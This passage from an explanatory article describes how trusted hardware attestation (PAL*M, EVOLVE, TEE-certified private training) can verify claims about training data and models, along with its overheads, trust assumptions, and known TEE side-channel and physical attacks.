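where *D* is the dataset and *A* the distribution of some attribute in it. *M* is the trained model, *T* the training settings, *R* the model's architecture and *K* the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The signed report contains a hash of each item, so the verifier doesn't need to see the dataset or the model.

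Further definitions cover the steps between the raw data and the finished product:

| Operation | What the report establishes |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing | The processed dataset came from the original dataset |
| Binding | Two different kinds of hash came from the same dataset |
| Fine-tuning or compression | The new model came from the stated model, settings and data |
| Evaluation | The model achieved the stated score on the test data |
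| Chat session | The model gave the answer, with the earlier conversation as context |

The verifier has to link these reports through their hashes. If the hospital counts the women in its original X-rays, then crops the images and trains on the cropped versions, the statistical report and the training report contain different dataset hashes. A preprocessing report links the two reports because it contains both hashes.

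Attestation by trusted hardware gives good evidence of which data produced a model. The measured program hashes the data it trains on, so a developer can't secretly add another dataset to the run.

But the regulator also has to understand what the preprocessing code does. If it discards blurred images, and most of those show women, the original count no longer describes the training data. She could ask for a new count on the processed images. If the hospital fine-tuned an existing model, that model's maker would have to supply a training report too.

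As with replays, the developer would have to register each run in advance, because a timestamp does not reveal runs that it discarded.

### Hashing records in any order

If a dataset fits into the trust domain's protected memory, the program can load it, hash it once and use it safely. Larger datasets stay on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could swap a record after an initial hash but before training. PAL\*M therefore hashes each of these records as the program reads it.

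Training programs usually read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order. PAL\*M instead multiplies the records' hashes together, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime number *q*:

$$\text{MSH}(D) = \prod_{i} h(d_i \,\|\, i) \pmod q$$

Here *dᵢ* is the record at position *i*, *h* is a hash function and ‖ joins the record to its position number. Suppose *q* is 101 (the real *q* has 2,048 bits) and three records have the hashes 17, 40 and 9. Their product is 6,120, which leaves a remainder of 60 when divided by 101. The program gets the same remainder whatever order it multiplies the hashes in.

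The position number also prevents the owner from tampering with the order of the records. Without it, the owner could return them in a different order from the one the program requested and still get the same product. That could matter because the order of training data can affect how fairly a model treats different groups.

The method requires the program to read every record exactly once. For operations that use only part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree.

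Multiplication also creates a confidentiality problem. If the hospital publishes this value before and after adding one patient to the end of the dataset, anyone can divide the second value by the first in modular arithmetic and get the hash of just her record and its position. If the record is short, they could then guess its contents and check each guess against the hash, unless the hospital had added a secret random number to the record before hashing it.

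### What the measurements cost

Chantasantitam and colleagues compared PAL\*M with a baseline that ran the same operations on the same protected machine without the hashing and signing. The statistics in the table come from BookCorpus, a collection of text from unpublished novels. GPT-2 was trained on the same collection. Llama-3.1-8B is a language model with 8 billion weights.

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | PAL\*M's share of total time |
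|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset statistics, data in memory | 339.1 min | 339.2 min | 0.02% |
| Dataset statistics, data on disk | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 42.5% |
| Training GPT-2, data on disk | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, data on disk | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Chat session of 50 questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 11.4% |

The paper's summary gives an overhead below 11% for common operations, but the chat session and one evaluation slightly exceeded that. These percentages are shares of the total time, so they are smaller than the usual measure, which is the increase over the time taken without PAL\*M. Calculating statistics from disk took 74% longer with PAL\*M.

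Hashing a record from disk took about 2.5 milliseconds, regardless of what the program did with it. This was short compared with the roughly 43 milliseconds of training per record, but about as long as the statistical program took to process one. However, a hospital can reuse the report on its statistics for every model it trains on the same data.

A different version of the hash, based on elliptic curves, cut measurement time for dataset statistics by 47%. But its running time depends on the data and could leak information about private records, so the researchers recommend it only for public datasets.

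The only model trained from scratch in the PAL\*M experiments was GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on a single GPU. PAL\*M assumes that a model's weights fit into one GPU's memory. For larger runs, each machine could hash its own part of the dataset and the results could be multiplied together, but PAL\*M leaves the security of distributed training to future work.

### The cost of confidential GPUs

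PAL\*M's figures exclude the overhead of running in a TEE, because the comparison runs also took place inside one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measures that overhead by running identical jobs with TDX and the GPUs' confidential mode switched on and off. The tests used a server with eight B200 GPUs, which are a generation newer than the H100.

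Training usually took 11% to 13% longer in confidential mode. For a model with 41 billion weights, the time per step rose from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds. The GPUs calculated as fast as before, but they had to encrypt everything they sent each other. With less precise 8-bit numbers, the overhead was 24%.

Answering queries took 1% to 3% longer on well-configured software, but standard software ran 30% to 40% slower. Each command to a GPU took at least 12 microseconds longer, and some programs made the GPU wait while they copied each result through the encrypted connection.

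If PAL\*M's overhead for GPT-2 carried over to this hardware, attested training would take about a fifth longer than ordinary training. This is a rough estimate, since the two studies used different models and GPUs. Even if it is several times too low, the overhead would still be tiny compared with that of a zero-knowledge proof.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so they may have a commercial interest in reporting low overhead. They did not measure start-up or attestation time, or test whether the protection holds. Their results cover only one server, while leading models train on many. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network, so data must take a slower route through the main processors. The overhead of a large run could therefore be considerably higher.

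### What happens after launch

The hash of a software image shows which program started, but a program with a security flaw may not keep working as intended. In the X-ray example, the hospital supplies the data, so it could prepare a malformed record that exploits a bug in the code that loads the X-rays. It could then take control of the program and replace a result of 30% with 50%, and the regulator would receive the false figure with a valid signature.

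This is a realistic worry. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, point to known flaws in PyTorch and TensorFlow, the most common machine-learning tools, and in a widely used format for saving models. Their system, EVOLVE, adds evidence about what the program did after launch:

1. Before deployment, a modified compiler redirects most of the program's memory writes, and every function call whose destination is decided at run time, through a small monitor.
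2. When a request arrives, the monitor records which operation the user asked for, such as a prediction by a certain model.
3. During the run, it blocks any other operation from writing to the output, and blocks all attempts to alter the input or the monitor's own records.
4. It keeps four flags, which show whether the operation started, whether it finished, and whether any forbidden write or call occurred.
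5. The hardware signs the flags together with the input and output, and the verifier rejects the result unless all four are correct.

The researchers proved that the monitor's basic checks follow their specifications, but they did not verify the whole monitor. On average, a request took 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times for small neural networks. The worst case took 3.73 times as long.

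EVOLVE does not yet solve the problem for training. Its prototype only makes predictions with small models on an ordinary processor. Supporting GPUs would be difficult because their drivers need a full operating system, and the monitor cannot observe what a GPU writes to its own memory. The flags also only show which code wrote the output, so a bug inside the requested operation could produce a wrong answer and leave all four flags correct.

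### Certifying private training on older GPUs

Many GPUs still in use, such as NVIDIA's A100, have no TEE. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* describes a way to certify differentially private training on them by having a protected main processor supervise the untrusted GPU.

The TEE keeps the official copy of the weights and generates the noise. At each step, the GPU calculates how every record in the batch would change the weights, limits each record's influence and sends the average to the TEE. After receiving the average, the TEE randomly chooses whether to repeat the calculation, with a 10% chance of doing so. It then adds the noise and updates the weights. This is a form of replay that runs inside the TEE, so no outside verifier has to handle the data and the developer can't predict which steps will be checked.

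The two processors round numbers differently, so the TEE has to accept small discrepancies. A dishonest developer could exploit this by making a small false change at every step. The TEE therefore adds up the discrepancies it finds and stops the training if the total exceeds a limit. It also repeats the most doubtful calculations at higher precision.

The checks made training 4.4% to 14.9% slower than ordinary private training on a GPU. Training the same language models entirely inside the main processor's TEE took about eight to nine times as long.

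A developer who cheats on 40 steps has a 98.5% chance of being caught, before allowing for the tolerated discrepancies. Cheating on a few steps is harder to detect, but the researchers argue that the developer gains little from it. In their experiments, 50 false steps improved most models by less than one percentage point, and membership inference tests showed no measurable increase in leakage.

Those experiments assume that the developer wants a more accurate model. A developer who wants to expose one person's data could do far more harm. If *N* is the number of records and *M* of the *T* steps are false, the privacy parameter could in the worst case rise from ε to about ε′, where

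$$\frac{\varepsilon'}{\varepsilon} \approx \sqrt{1 + \frac{M}{T}\left(4N^2 - 1\right)}$$

With 1,000 records and five false steps out of 5,000, ε would be about 63 times as high, so a declared ε of 2 would become 126, which is effectively no protection. The developer would have a 59% chance of escaping the checks. The certificate is therefore good evidence that a developer did not skimp on noise to improve its model, but weak evidence that it did not deliberately leak a particular record.

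The GPU also stores the training data unencrypted. The scheme hides the records from the auditor, but not from the developer or from a cloud company that runs the GPU.

### What the verifier has to trust

Anyone who relies on a PAL\*M report has to trust several parties and conditions:

- Intel and NVIDIA must have designed their chips correctly and must protect the keys that certify them. Someone with Intel's certifying key could make a fake chip look genuine.
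- The measured software must do what its authors claim. It includes an operating system and PyTorch as well as the program that counts the women, and somebody has to confirm that the published source code produces the measured hash.
- The machine must not leak secrets through side channels, which are indirect signs of what a program is doing, such as its timing or power use.
- Nobody may have tampered with the hardware.

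Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols, and found none. But for this check they assumed that the hardware and the measured software could be trusted. They also excluded side channels and physical attacks from the threats PAL\*M is meant to withstand, and referred readers to separate work on side-channel defences.

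A side channel could reveal the data even if the attestation report is accurate. Suppose the counting program runs an extra instruction for each record of a woman. A cloud company that could time the program closely enough might learn the sex shown in every record. Careful programmers avoid this by making the program do the same work for every record, but that is hard to guarantee across all the software in a trust domain.

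### Attacks on TEEs

Researchers have attacked TDX through side channels several times. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite attacks from 2024 and 2025 in which the host interrupts a trust domain after almost every instruction to follow what the domain is doing, and a 2025 attack that measures power use remotely. Manufacturers can often respond to software attacks with updates. A TDX report identifies the version of Intel's module, so a verifier can reject machines that have not installed the updates.

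Physical attacks are harder to fix. Researchers disclosed one such attack, TEE.fail, in October 2025. An attacker places a device between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic, using equipment that cost the researchers less than $1,000. They recovered secret keys from TEEs made by Intel and AMD, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports. Both companies replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

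A stolen signing key does more damage than a leaked record. Its holder can sign a report for any program and any dataset, even if the program never ran on that data in a TEE, and the signature will look genuine. For example, a hospital with the key could claim any share of women in its dataset. The manufacturer can revoke the key only if it learns of the theft.

### When the developer owns the machine

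PAL\*M is meant to stop a malicious prover from producing false reports, and it assumes that the attacker controls all the software outside the trust domain. This covers a developer who owns the machine and attacks only through software. But the developer can also open the server, and PAL\*M assumes that there are no physical attacks. Cloud customers rely on locked data centres to make such attacks unlikely, but locks don't protect against a developer who already has physical access to the machine.

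A report from a developer's own machine still has some value. It rules out honest mistakes and prevents a dishonest employee who lacks access to the hardware from faking a result. Forging a report would take skilled engineers, any of whom might later reveal it, and would be much harder to excuse in court than an inaccurate model card. This may be enough for a routine claim about the balance of a dataset, but it is weaker evidence in a copyright dispute worth billions, where the developer could easily afford the engineers.

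If a neutral company hosts the machine, the developer loses physical access, and the host has no obvious reason to care what share of the X-rays show women. The claim then remains credible even if the hardware has a physical weakness, as long as the host does not help the developer. But the hospital takes on a risk it would not face on its own machine, because a host that broke the TEE could read the X-rays.

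The verifier also has to know that the report came from the neutral host. A developer could take a signing key from its own server and claim that the training ran on the host. To prevent this, the host could give verifiers a list of its chips, and they could reject reports from any other chip.

Finding a neutral host may be difficult for the largest models. Some companies with enough GPUs, such as Google, develop competing models, and other large developers train in data centres they control. A regulator could instead put inspectors or tamper-evident seals in the developer's data centre. The inspectors would guard the machines without needing to see the data, but would have to stay for the whole training run.
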